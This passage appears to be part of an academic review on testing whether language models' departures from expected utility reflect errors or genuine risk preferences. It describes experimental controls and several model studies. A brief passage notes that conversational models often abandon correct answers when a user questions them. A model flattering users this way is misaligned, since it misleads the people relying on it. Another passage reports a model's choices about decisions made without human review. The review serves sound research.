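The reverse happened. Subjects took the safe option in 43% of the lottery choices with confidence below 50, which were 11% of the total, and in 78% of the others. The common ratio effect was −15 points for the low-confidence choices and +19 points for the others. Taken at face value, these figures imply that subjects err when they are not risk averse, rather than when they are.

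A follow-up with 600 new subjects suggests a simpler reading, that people who gamble report less confidence because they are less sure of the result, even if they would gamble again. The subjects studied examples of eight possible reasons for being less than fully confident, took a short test on them, and then rated each reason. Four of the reasons implied that the choice could have been better, such as not understanding the options or relying on a doubtful shortcut. The other four, such as being nearly indifferent, did not. For half of the lottery choices, the top-rated reason was that the chosen option was risky. A reason implying that the choice could have been better was rated highest for only 22% of lottery choices, compared with 52% of choices in the riskless tasks.

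The same ambiguity affects models. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, had twelve models rate their confidence in their answers to classic questions from psychology. Answers rated above 0.9 were less likely to repeat the typical human departure from expected utility. That could be because confident answers contain fewer errors, or because models give lower ratings to gambles and close calls.

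The other broad sign is that risky choices follow the same pattern as errors in riskless ones. The mirror experiments test for this. Bernheim and colleagues found the match when subjects filled in the tables last, but it weakened when they filled them in first or when the screen said that a task involved no risk.

| Group in the main experiment | Safe option taken, sure amount offered | Fall when probabilities are divided by five |
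|---|---|---|
| Lotteries, tables filled in last | 76% | 17 points |
| Riskless tasks, tables filled in last | 64% | 14 points |
| Riskless tasks, tables filled in first | 55% | 6 points |
| Of these, tasks that the subject took for a lottery | 71% | 23 points |
| Of these, all other tasks | 53% | 4 points |

In 12% of the riskless tasks where the table came first, the subject wrote down payments that varied with the ticket, as if the task were a lottery. Those tasks account for about half of the remaining pattern. In another experiment, which copied Oprea's format, 1,200 people saw the same picture for the risky and riskless versions. Among the half who were also reminded that there was no risk, riskless choices showed almost no sign of the pattern, although 27% of those choices were wrong. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that finding the same pattern in risky and riskless choices does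 not show that the risky choices are errors, because people who mistake a riskless task for a lottery will apply their risk preferences to it.

They also tested Oprea's suggestion that people who fail a comprehension quiz are mainly careless people who take shortcuts everywhere. If so, people without quiz errors should show weaker risk patterns in real lotteries. In the main experiment, however, people without errors took the sure amount 77% of the time, compared with 71% for people with errors. Researchers studying models should ask them what the mirror pays on each ticket, and separate answers that describe a lottery from answers that contain a wrong sum.

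### A finished calculation in the prompt

Experimenters can remove the need for arithmetic by supplying the calculation. For a choice between a sure $70 and an 80% chance of $100, they add a line to the prompt such as "0.8 × 100 = 80, so the gamble is worth $80 on average", then compare choices with and without it. A model that took the $70 because it skipped the multiplication should now choose the gamble. The square-root chooser should still take the $70, because it wasn't choosing by expected value.

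Bernheim and colleagues warn that such a comparison can mislead. A statement can change the choice by hinting at what the experimenter wants, even if it concerns something the chooser doesn't care about. It can also have no effect on a chooser who does care, because they had already taken the point into account. Hints are a greater risk with models, which have seen many exercises where the expected value is the answer.

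A second supplied statement helps show whether the model is treating the expected value as a hint about which option to choose. The experimenter can replace the expected value with an equally true remark that favours the sure sum, such as "the gamble pays nothing one time in five". If the model gambles after the expected value and refuses after the remark, it is following whichever statement it was given. The experimenter can also supply a false result, for example that the gamble is worth $60 on average. A model that then takes the $70 has accepted the number without checking it, and its response to the correct calculation shows only that it accepted that number unchecked too.

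A related treatment asks the model to do the calculation itself. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* with the St. Petersburg game, in which a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if the first toss is heads and doubles with each further toss. Each possible game length adds $1 to the expected value (half of $2, a quarter of $4 and so on), so the total is infinite, yet people offer only small sums to play. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 of 28 models also named a finite price, with a median of $10. When the prompt told them to work out the expected value first, 23 still named a finite price, and the median was $20. Most of the models could evidently calculate an infinite value and still offer a modest price.

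The result applies only to models that can calculate expected value, since Huang and colleagues dropped 18 open models that got it wrong in early trials. Excluding whole models is a reasonable comprehension check for this purpose, but it means the remaining 28 can't show how often arithmetic failure produces a cautious price.

An experimenter can also supply a method instead of a result. Bini and colleagues told their models, none newer than 2024, to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility. This raised the share of answers they scored as rational by about 4 percentage points on questions about preferences. They then added a four-step procedure (list the possible levels of wealth, assign utilities, weight them by probability and add them up), which produced no improvement on three questions based on prospect theory.

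If the models had failed only because they did not know how to compare lotteries, the procedure should have helped. But the answer format listed the choice first, so a model that answered in order would have chosen before taking any of the four steps.

The scoring also mixes consistency with risk preference. In one question, the model receives $1,000 and chooses between a sure $500 more and a 50% chance of $1,000 more. In the other, it receives $2,000 and chooses between a sure loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. The final amounts are the same, so an EU maximiser must choose the same way in both. Bini and colleagues count taking the sure option twice as rational and gambling twice as "other", although gambling twice is equally consistent. They also told the models to use a utility function that flattens as wealth grows, which amounts to telling them to be risk averse. The score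 could therefore change because the models corrected a mistake or because they followed that instruction.

### Dominated options

A question with a dominated option tests every step from reading to answering without assuming anything about the chooser's tastes. The experimenter mixes these questions with the others and records how often the chooser takes the worse option. If the chooser takes the worse option 5% of the time but violates expected utility on 30% of ordinary questions, random answers explain only a small part of the violations.

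The test works only if the dominated question is about as hard as the questions of interest. Almost any model will prefer an 80% chance of $100 to an 80% chance of $90, and passing that test says little about a lottery with three outcomes. A harder question might offer these two options:

- a 10% chance of $50, and otherwise nothing;
- a 5% chance of $50, a 5% chance of $45, and otherwise nothing.

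The second option is worse, but it lists two ways to win. A chooser who counts winning outcomes will take it. So will a chooser who applies Tversky and Kahneman's weighting curve to each stated probability separately, because 5% counts as about 13% and 10% as about 19%. With linear utility, that chooser values the first option at $9.32 and the second at $12.50. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 theory avoids this by applying the curve to the total chance of winning at least a given amount, which gives the second option a value of $9.04. Taking a dominated option is therefore a mistake, but it can result from a systematic way of handling probabilities as well as from misreading or carelessness.

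Dominance can also be violated across two questions. Taking a lottery over a sure $16 and later taking a sure $14 over the same lottery is inconsistent for anyone who prefers more money. Bernheim and colleagues found such reversals in 6% of 1,614 pairs, and in three-quarters of those reversals the subject had filled in both tables correctly. Someone nearly indifferent between the lottery and the sure amounts could reverse without misunderstanding anything, so an experimenter looking for errors should use a gap wider than $2.

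Huang and colleagues' experiment includes a test of this sort, although they describe it differently. One version of their game stops after 20 tosses, pays about $1 million if no heads has appeared, and has an expected value of $21. The original game pays the same if heads comes within 20 tosses and more if it doesn't, so nobody should offer more for the short version. Huang and colleagues classed 26 of the 28 models, run at a temperature of 0.7, as bidding the short version's expected value, but that class also includes infinite or impossible bids. Half of the finite bids for the original game were $10 or less. At least 11 models therefore appear to have offered more for the short version than for the original.

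This casts doubt on whether the $10 price measures caution. The original game is a famous puzzle, and a model may repeat the kind of price that people give in discussions of it. Risk aversion would have lowered the price for both games, but most models gave the ordinary answer for the short version. Huang and colleagues turned off reasoning in most of the models and asked for only a number, so the results don't show how these models would bid after working through both games.

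### Showing the conflict and inviting a change

When two answers together violate an axiom of expected utility, the experimenter can show the chooser both, explain the rule and offer a chance to change either. A person who changes an answer on reflection is in effect calling it an error, while one who understands the rule and keeps both answers gives some evidence of a preference that expected utility can't describe.

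In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people a written argument against the choices they had made in Allais's problem and a similar one about unknown probabilities, then let them choose again. People who had violated the independence axiom read an argument for it, and the others read an argument against it. Most kept their original choices, and the argument for the axiom persuaded few of those who had violated it.

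Kirby Nielsen, who co-wrote the 2026 paper on improvable choices, and John Rehbeck reached a different result in 2022. They first let subjects pick the rules they wanted their decisions to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. When a choice broke a rule they had picked, subjects could change the choice, drop the rule or leave the conflict. Many people wanted to follow the standard axioms, and many revised their choices to fit. The experiment also offered rules that stated the opposite of the axioms, and subjects picked these much less often, so they weren't accepting whatever the experimenter proposed.

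The difference may come from who proposes the rule. Slovic and Tversky gave subjects an argument for a principle they had never endorsed, while Nielsen and Rehbeck showed subjects that their decisions conflicted with a principle they had chosen. In both designs, subjects may revise because they have reconsidered or because they defer to the experimenter, and they may refuse to revise out of stubbornness.

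Deference is a more serious problem with language models. Developers train conversational models partly on human ratings, and such models often abandon a correct answer when a user questions it. A model that changes its choice after reading about the independence axiom may be reacting to having its choice questioned, regardless of the argument for the axiom.

Experiments that let models revise their choices should challenge consistent answers too. Suppose a model violates independence in 100 pairs of choices and revises 70 of them after reading an argument for the axiom. In another 100 pairs, it first obeys the axiom, then changes 60 into violations after reading an equally confident argument against it. Most of the apparent corrections are then agreement with the latest argument. A third group of pairs, with a prompt that invites the model to reconsider but gives no argument, would measure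 how often the answers change anyway.

It also matters which answer a model revises. A model that took a sure $3,000 and then a 20% chance of $4,000 can restore consistency by gambling in the first question or by taking the 25% chance of $3,000 in the second. If it makes the same change when the order is reversed and the arguments are reworded, the conflict may have brought out a settled view about the risk. A model that always changes whichever answer the prompt mentioned last has no such view.

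Describing an error to a model can also make the error more likely. Bini and colleagues gave their models a summary of prospect theory's account of human biases and told them to avoid those mistakes. The share of rational answers fell by about 29 percentage points, and that of human-like answers rose by about 20. Putting a violation in the prompt may have a similar effect.

A person who revises a choice may remember the reason the next time, but a model that answers in a fresh session has no record of the argument and will usually repeat the original violation. The revised answer therefore shows how the model chooses when given the argument, and an experimenter has to decide whether the study is about the model with the argument or without it.

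### A design that combines the controls

These controls could be combined into one design, which none of the studies described so far has run. It would vary three things for each lottery. The probability would appear as a percentage, as a count such as 1 in 5, or as odds. The model would answer with only a label, write out its own calculation first, or receive the finished calculation. The payment rule would be the lottery's own or that of its mirror. This gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 versions of every question.

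In each version, the experimenter offers a range of sure amounts, swaps the order of the options and repeats every question in fresh sessions. The lottery's value is the sure amount at which the majority choice switches. The experimenter puts comprehension questions and dominated options in separate sessions so that they don't prompt a calculation in versions meant to have none.

For a 20% chance of $100, with an expected value of $20, five simple choosers would give these values:

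| Chooser | Percentage, lottery, label only | Odds, lottery, label only | Odds, mirror, label only | Odds, lottery, own calculation | Odds, lottery, supplied calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading: takes odds of 4 to 1 against as 25% | $20 | $25 | $25 | $25 | $20 |
| Arithmetic error: guesses the product and overshoots by half | $30 | $30 | $30 | $20 | $20 |
| Noise: answers at random one time in five | $20 | $20 | $20 | $20 | $20 |
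| Preference: square-root utility | $4 | $4 | $20 | $4 | $4 |
| Square-root utility until it calculates, then expected value | $4 | $4 | $20 | $20 | $20 |

If a model misreads probabilities, its choices differ between formats, and the same difference appears in the mirror. The model's own calculation doesn't remove the difference, because it correctly multiplies the wrong probability. The effect of an arithmetic error is the same in every format and under both payment rules, and it disappears once the calculation is done. Noise leaves the majority choice correct, but the random chooser takes the worse option 10% of the time, even when the sure amount is $1 or $90. The effect of a preference is the same in every format and remains after the calculation, but it is absent from the mirror.

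Human-like probability weighting also fits the preference pattern, but with different dollar values. A chooser with straight-line utility and a γ of 0.61 would value the lottery at about $26 in every format and the mirror at $20. In the odds format, $26 is close to the misreader's $25, but the two choosers' values for the mirror differ.

The chooser in the last row is the hardest to identify. Like the one who guesses the product, it moves to $20 once anyone does the calculation, so in an experiment without mirrors both would look like they were making arithmetic errors. They differ in the mirror with no calculation, where the guesser answers $30 and the other chooser answers $20. This comparison works only if the model does no more arithmetic for the mirror than for the lottery.

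Real models will probably combine several causes. A chooser with square-root utility who misreads odds would value the lottery at $4 when the probability is stated as a percentage and at $6.25 when it is stated as odds. The same chooser would value the mirror at $25 with odds. The mirror valuation shows the size of the reading error, and the lottery valuation with percentages shows the risk preference. Estimating the error and the preference still requires lotteries at several probabilities.

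With seven sure amounts, both orders and 25 repeats, a single lottery takes 350 answers per version and 6,300 for the full set. Current models that always reason before they answer can't complete the label-only versions. For those models, the design can still detect misreading and a taste for or against risk that remains after calculation, but it can't show whether the calculation replaced an earlier attitude to risk.

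## Which departures from expected utility remain after the controls

As models improve, they should make fewer errors in reading and multiplying, but their preferences need not weaken. A departure from expected utility that persists or grows with capability is therefore less likely to come from a lack of skill. Comparing weak models with strong ones is a rough control that needs no new questions, and two studies that did this found opposite trends.

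### Expected utility in more capable models

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models come closer to expected utility. They used each model's pairwise choices to estimate its utilities for outcomes and for lotteries over those outcomes. If a model obeys expected utility, a lottery with equal chances of X and Y should have a utility halfway between those of X and Y. They measured departures from expected utility by the average distance between a lottery's estimated utility and the value that expected utility predicts for it. They measured capability by the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

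Models with higher MMLU scores tended to be closer to expected utility, both when lotteries stated their probabilities and when they were implicit, meaning the model had to infer the probabilities of uncertain events. For implicit lotteries, the correlation between MMLU score and distance from expected utility was −67.6%, so differences in score account for a little under half of the variation in distance between models. In one example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election roughly equalled the average utility of the individual candidates, weighted by their chances.

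Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models acquire coherent values as they get larger. They take the implicit lotteries as a sign that the models do more than put probabilities into a formula.

Another possible explanation is that the models only become more competent. A stronger model multiplies better, knows more about elections and gives steadier answers, and each of these could shrink the distance from expected utility without any change in what the model prefers. Steadier answers alone could shrink it a lot. Suppose a model obeys expected utility perfectly, but random answering adds an independent error with standard deviation s to every estimated utility. For an even-odds lottery, the average distance would be about 0.98s, so halving the noise would halve the apparent violation. The implicit lotteries are evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, because they contain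 no percentages to misread.

The test is also stricter than the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which require only that some utility function fits the choices. Mazeika and colleagues estimate their utility function from how often a model picks one outcome over another. A model that chooses without noise always picks the outcome it prefers, so its choice frequencies show the order of its utilities but not the distances between them. It could therefore satisfy every axiom and still fail the test.

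Even-odds lotteries between two outcomes that a model ranks reliably require almost no calculation, so they would help to separate the two readings. If numeracy explains the trend, small models should do about as well as large ones on these lotteries. If values become more coherent, departures from expected utility should still shrink with capability. Either way, the experimenter would have to estimate the noise from repeated answers and allow for it. Another option is to compare models that do equally well on direct questions about expected values but differ in general ability.

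### Preference questions and belief questions

Bini and colleagues asked each of 12 models 16 classic psychology questions, 100 times per question. Six of the questions concern preferences, such as attitudes to losses, unknown probabilities and delay. The other ten concern beliefs and have a correct answer, such as whether a run of heads makes tails more likely. The models were a large recent model, a smaller recent one and an older one from each of the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families.

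The table shows how the share of each kind of answer changed, in percentage points, after allowing for differences between families. A human-like answer departs from the rational answer in the same way most people's answers do.

| Comparison | Preferences: rational | Preferences: human-like | Beliefs: rational | Beliefs: human-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large recent models against older ones | −23 | +27 | +41 | −33 |
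| Large recent models against smaller recent ones | −33 | +22 | +24 | −16 |

All of these changes are statistically significant except the 22-point rise in human-like preference answers. The belief results are what one would expect if errors shrink as models become more capable. The preference results show the opposite pattern, and Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may pass human tastes on to the models.

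Memorization could produce the same split. The questions come from famous papers, and discussions of them usually give the correct answer to a belief question and the typical human answer to a preference question. A larger model that had memorized more of these discussions would look more rational on beliefs and more human on preferences. Changing the amounts and wording in the questions would help test this.

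The comparison by size has other weaknesses. It treats GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, although GPT-4o has the higher MMLU score (88.7 against 86.5). It also averages only six preference questions, so a single question can change the average a lot. The four large recent models never gave the human-like answer on the probability-weighting question but gave it in every run on the question about unknown probabilities.

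That question is based on Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, in which one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and another holds 100 in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on the known urn whether red or black wins. No single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn can justify both choices, because red and black would each need a chance below 50%. Ambiguity aversion in this form is a real violation of expected utility, and it seems the most likely to persist with better reasoning. Qwen3-4B also strongly preferred a known chance to an unknown one with its thinking turned on. However, the models may be repeating a remembered answer, and neither result came with a check that the model understood the unknown option.

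The two studies are compatible. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over lotteries in general, while Bini and colleagues used questions that psychologists chose because people's answers depart from the rational standard. A model could handle most lotteries better than its predecessor and still give the typical human answer to a famous puzzle.

### Attitudes that persist in newer models

In a more recent risk benchmark, Mikaelson and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families, using even-odds gambles set in realistic stories or paid in tokens worth money. The newer model chose the option with the higher expected value more often in every family except Zhipu AI's GLM.

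Mikaelson and colleagues then examined 13,538 replies in which a model had chosen the option with the lower expected value. Two other models classified the reason given in each reply, and the researchers used only the classifications on which the two substantially agreed. Miscalculation explained 11% of GLM's departures and at most 5% of any other model's. Most models stated an expected value in at least 93% of these replies, and the figure was rarely wrong. Older models often calculated correctly but still chose the lower expected value because of the story.

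This is good evidence that bad arithmetic doesn't explain these departures. The evidence is weaker for odds that are harder to multiply, such as 37%. Mikaelson and colleagues also warn that a model's written explanation may not reflect how it reached its choice.

The remaining departures vary with the stakes. In one test, the gamble paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. To avoid the risk, Claude Opus 5 gave up about 5% of the expected value at $10 and about 15% at $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk neutral at $10 and gave up about 8% at $10 million. For comparison, a chooser with utility x^0.6 would give up 5% at any stake, and one with logarithmic utility would give up 13%. Opus 5's growing caution is consistent with expected utility, because a single utility function with higher relative risk aversion at larger amounts could describe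 it.

Some models also became more cautious when choosing for a human. For a 50% chance of 20 tokens, Opus 5's certainty equivalent was 9.10 when it chose for itself, 7.98 for a human and 9.48 for another AI. GPT-5.6 Sol's was 9.50 in all three cases. Opus 5's choices can be consistent with expected utility, because tokens for a human and tokens for an AI are different outcomes.

In the most striking case, Opus 5 had to choose between making 14 of every 100 decisions without human review and a gamble with an even chance of 80 or 10. It correctly calculated that the gamble averaged 45 but took the 14, explaining that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake. This choice doesn't maximize the expected number of independent decisions, but it doesn't violate expected utility if the model sees less autonomy as no worse.

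The benchmark uses even odds, so it can provide little evidence about violations of expected utility. Mikaelson and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not separate dislike of risk from the declining value of extra tokens or dollars, and they expect different framings to change the results. They don't know whether choices between lotteries predict what a model does when it acts on its own, and they note that the rare, extreme outcomes missing from their test may matter most for safety.

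*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) tests whether risk attitudes carry over between very different tasks. Six models and 100 people steered a drone through hidden wind, assigned an urgency level to a patient and divided money between safe and volatile assets. In each task, they rated the danger from 0 to 100. The researchers sorted the decisions into five levels from cautious to bold, then fitted a curve relating ratings to decisions. This separates a chooser that overestimates danger from one that judges it accurately and avoids it.

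Five of the six models kept the same order of boldness in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. Sun and colleagues left Grok 4 out when they calculated their agreement statistic, which makes the result look stronger than it is. Even so, only about 3.6% of random orderings of six models (26 of 720) would match a given order after dropping any one model, so the consistency is probably real.

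One model may look consistently bolder than another only because of how it uses the rating scale. Suppose two models judge a patient equally urgent, but one rates the danger 40 and the other 60. The second will look bolder because it responds to a 60 as the first responds to a 40. If it gives higher ratings in all three tasks, it will look bolder in all of them while making the same decisions as the first. Comparing the models' decisions under identical conditions would show whether this happens. The tasks also didn't state the probabilities of the outcomes, so the results can't show whether the models obey expected utility.

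### Which studies checked comprehension

None of these four studies asked the models separate comprehension questions about the lotteries and then analysed only the lotteries the models understood. Mazeika and colleagues presented options in both orders, which controls for position but not for misread probabilities. Bini and colleagues collected a confidence rating and a short explanation with each choice, but neither shows whether the model could state the odds.

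Mikaelson and colleagues came closest to controlling for misreading and miscalculation. For the profiles that combine results across scenarios, they dropped any scenario in which a model switched back and forth as the sure amount rose or failed an obvious choice at either end of the list. They also looked for arithmetic errors in the replies. Sun and colleagues controlled for how dangerous a model thinks the situation is, but not for whether it understood the facts. They asked for factual beliefs about the situation, such as wind strength, but didn't analyse the answers.

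### Errors, attitudes or no fixed preference

On one view, violations of expected utility are mostly errors. The evidence includes choices that change with the order of the options, the drop in violations when models think before answering, and the improvement on belief questions. Defenders can add that much of the caution in current models doesn't violate expected utility at all. Ambiguity aversion is harder to explain this way, because all the large models of 2023 and 2024 showed it in a question that needs no multiplication.

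Some departures may express stable attitudes. Opus 5's caution about its own autonomy followed a correct calculation, and Sun and colleagues found that the order of boldness among models held across unrelated tasks. But stability can also come from following a rule. Mikaelson and colleagues found that rewording a scenario hardly changed models' choices when the bad outcome had a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing. On a scale where 0.5 is risk neutrality, the certainty equivalent moved by 0.01 to 0.06, compared with 0.15 to 0.24 when the bad outcome was only a lower number. They suggest that a model stays consistent whenever the scenario offers one obvious rule, whether to maximise expected value or to protect the bridge.

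The format effects already suggested a third view, that the models have no fixed preference for errors to distort. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked how much that person would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change for the person to find two offers equally good.

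Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $300 for flight A, which costs $250, and up to $380 for flight B, which costs $340. The traveller gains $50 from A and $40 from B, so B would have to be $10 cheaper to match A. If the model instead answers that B would match A if it cost $15 more, it has reversed its own ranking.

Ford and colleagues fitted a set of dollar values to each model's average answers. The best fit was still off by about 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. When they compared the two kinds of question directly, the answers disagreed by more than chance in 42% to 88% of cases, depending on the model, and the preferred offer clearly reversed in 2% to 13%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest reversal rate, at six of 48 comparisons, so greater capability didn't remove the problem.

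These results are only indirect evidence about lotteries. The questions involved no risk and required the model to guess a described person's preferences. Ford and colleagues also assumed that each extra dollar matters equally to that person. A model with fixed values could fail the test if it consistently underestimated price differences in one kind of question, so the inconsistency could come from either systematic error or the absence of a preference.

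In the scenario about autonomy, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option did. A refusal isn't a choice between lotteries, but an experimenter who used only one order would get a very different picture of the model.

### When a persistent error counts as a preference

A model that always misreads a 5% chance as 14.6% makes the same choices as one with a preference for long shots, so a forecaster can treat the error as a preference. The difference matters to someone deciding whether to correct the model or respect its choice. If the model would stop overpaying for 5% chances once it read the probability correctly, the overpayment was an error.

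The controls give four criteria for a genuine preference. It should stay the same when the probability's format changes and when the model calculates correctly. It should also persist when the choice is challenged, provided that consistent answers are challenged just as confidently. Finally, a utility function fitted to some lotteries should predict choices between others.

No criterion is sufficient alone. A model that misreads every format in the same way passes the first, and a model that follows a remembered rule may pass all four. A person can reasonably be bold with money and cautious with health, so a fair test of transfer changes the amounts and probabilities but not the good at stake. The table applies the criteria to the main candidates.

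| Candidate | Same across wordings or formats | Survives a correct calculation | Survives a challenge | Transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity aversion in large models | Not tested | Some support, from Qwen3-4B with thinking on | Not tested | Not tested |
| Opus 5's caution about its own autonomy | Not established | Yes | Not tested | To other AI scenarios, such as influence and computing power |
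| Opus 5's caution with a 50% chance of 20 tokens | No, it shifts by up to 1.46 tokens | Not established | Not tested | Only partly, because caution grows with the stakes |
| Order of boldness among six models | Not tested | Not applicable | Not tested | Yes, for five of the six |

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden questioned the idea behind such criteria in a 2016 paper about human welfare. They criticised economists who treat departures from rational choice as mistakes and try to recover the true preferences underneath. They argued that this approach pictures a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe such an agent exists. Removing every error of reasoning may not leave one preference that holds in every context, because someone with perfect information, attention and self-control might still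 want cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is.

The objection is at least as serious for language models. The same model can choose by expected value under one prompt and refuse almost every gamble when told to act frightened, and it's unclear why either should count as its true attitude to risk. The objection also affects how Bernheim and colleagues define an improvable choice, because their definition relies on an imagined adviser who knows exactly what the chooser wants. If the chooser wants different things in different contexts, the adviser has to pick one of them.

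Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, replied to Infante and his co-authors that economists can correct people's mistakes without believing in an inner rational agent. Many mistakes are about facts. A model that reads odds of 19 to 1 against as a 95% chance is wrong whatever it prefers. We can identify that mistake, or a dominated choice, without assuming the model has a complete set of true preferences.

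This reply justifies correcting the errors, but it doesn't show that correcting them will leave one consistent preference. If a model converted every probability correctly and still valued a lottery differently when its probabilities were stated as percentages rather than odds, neither value would count as a measure of its preference under the criteria. On Infante et al.'s view, both may be accurate, and the experimenter should report each value with the wording that produced it.
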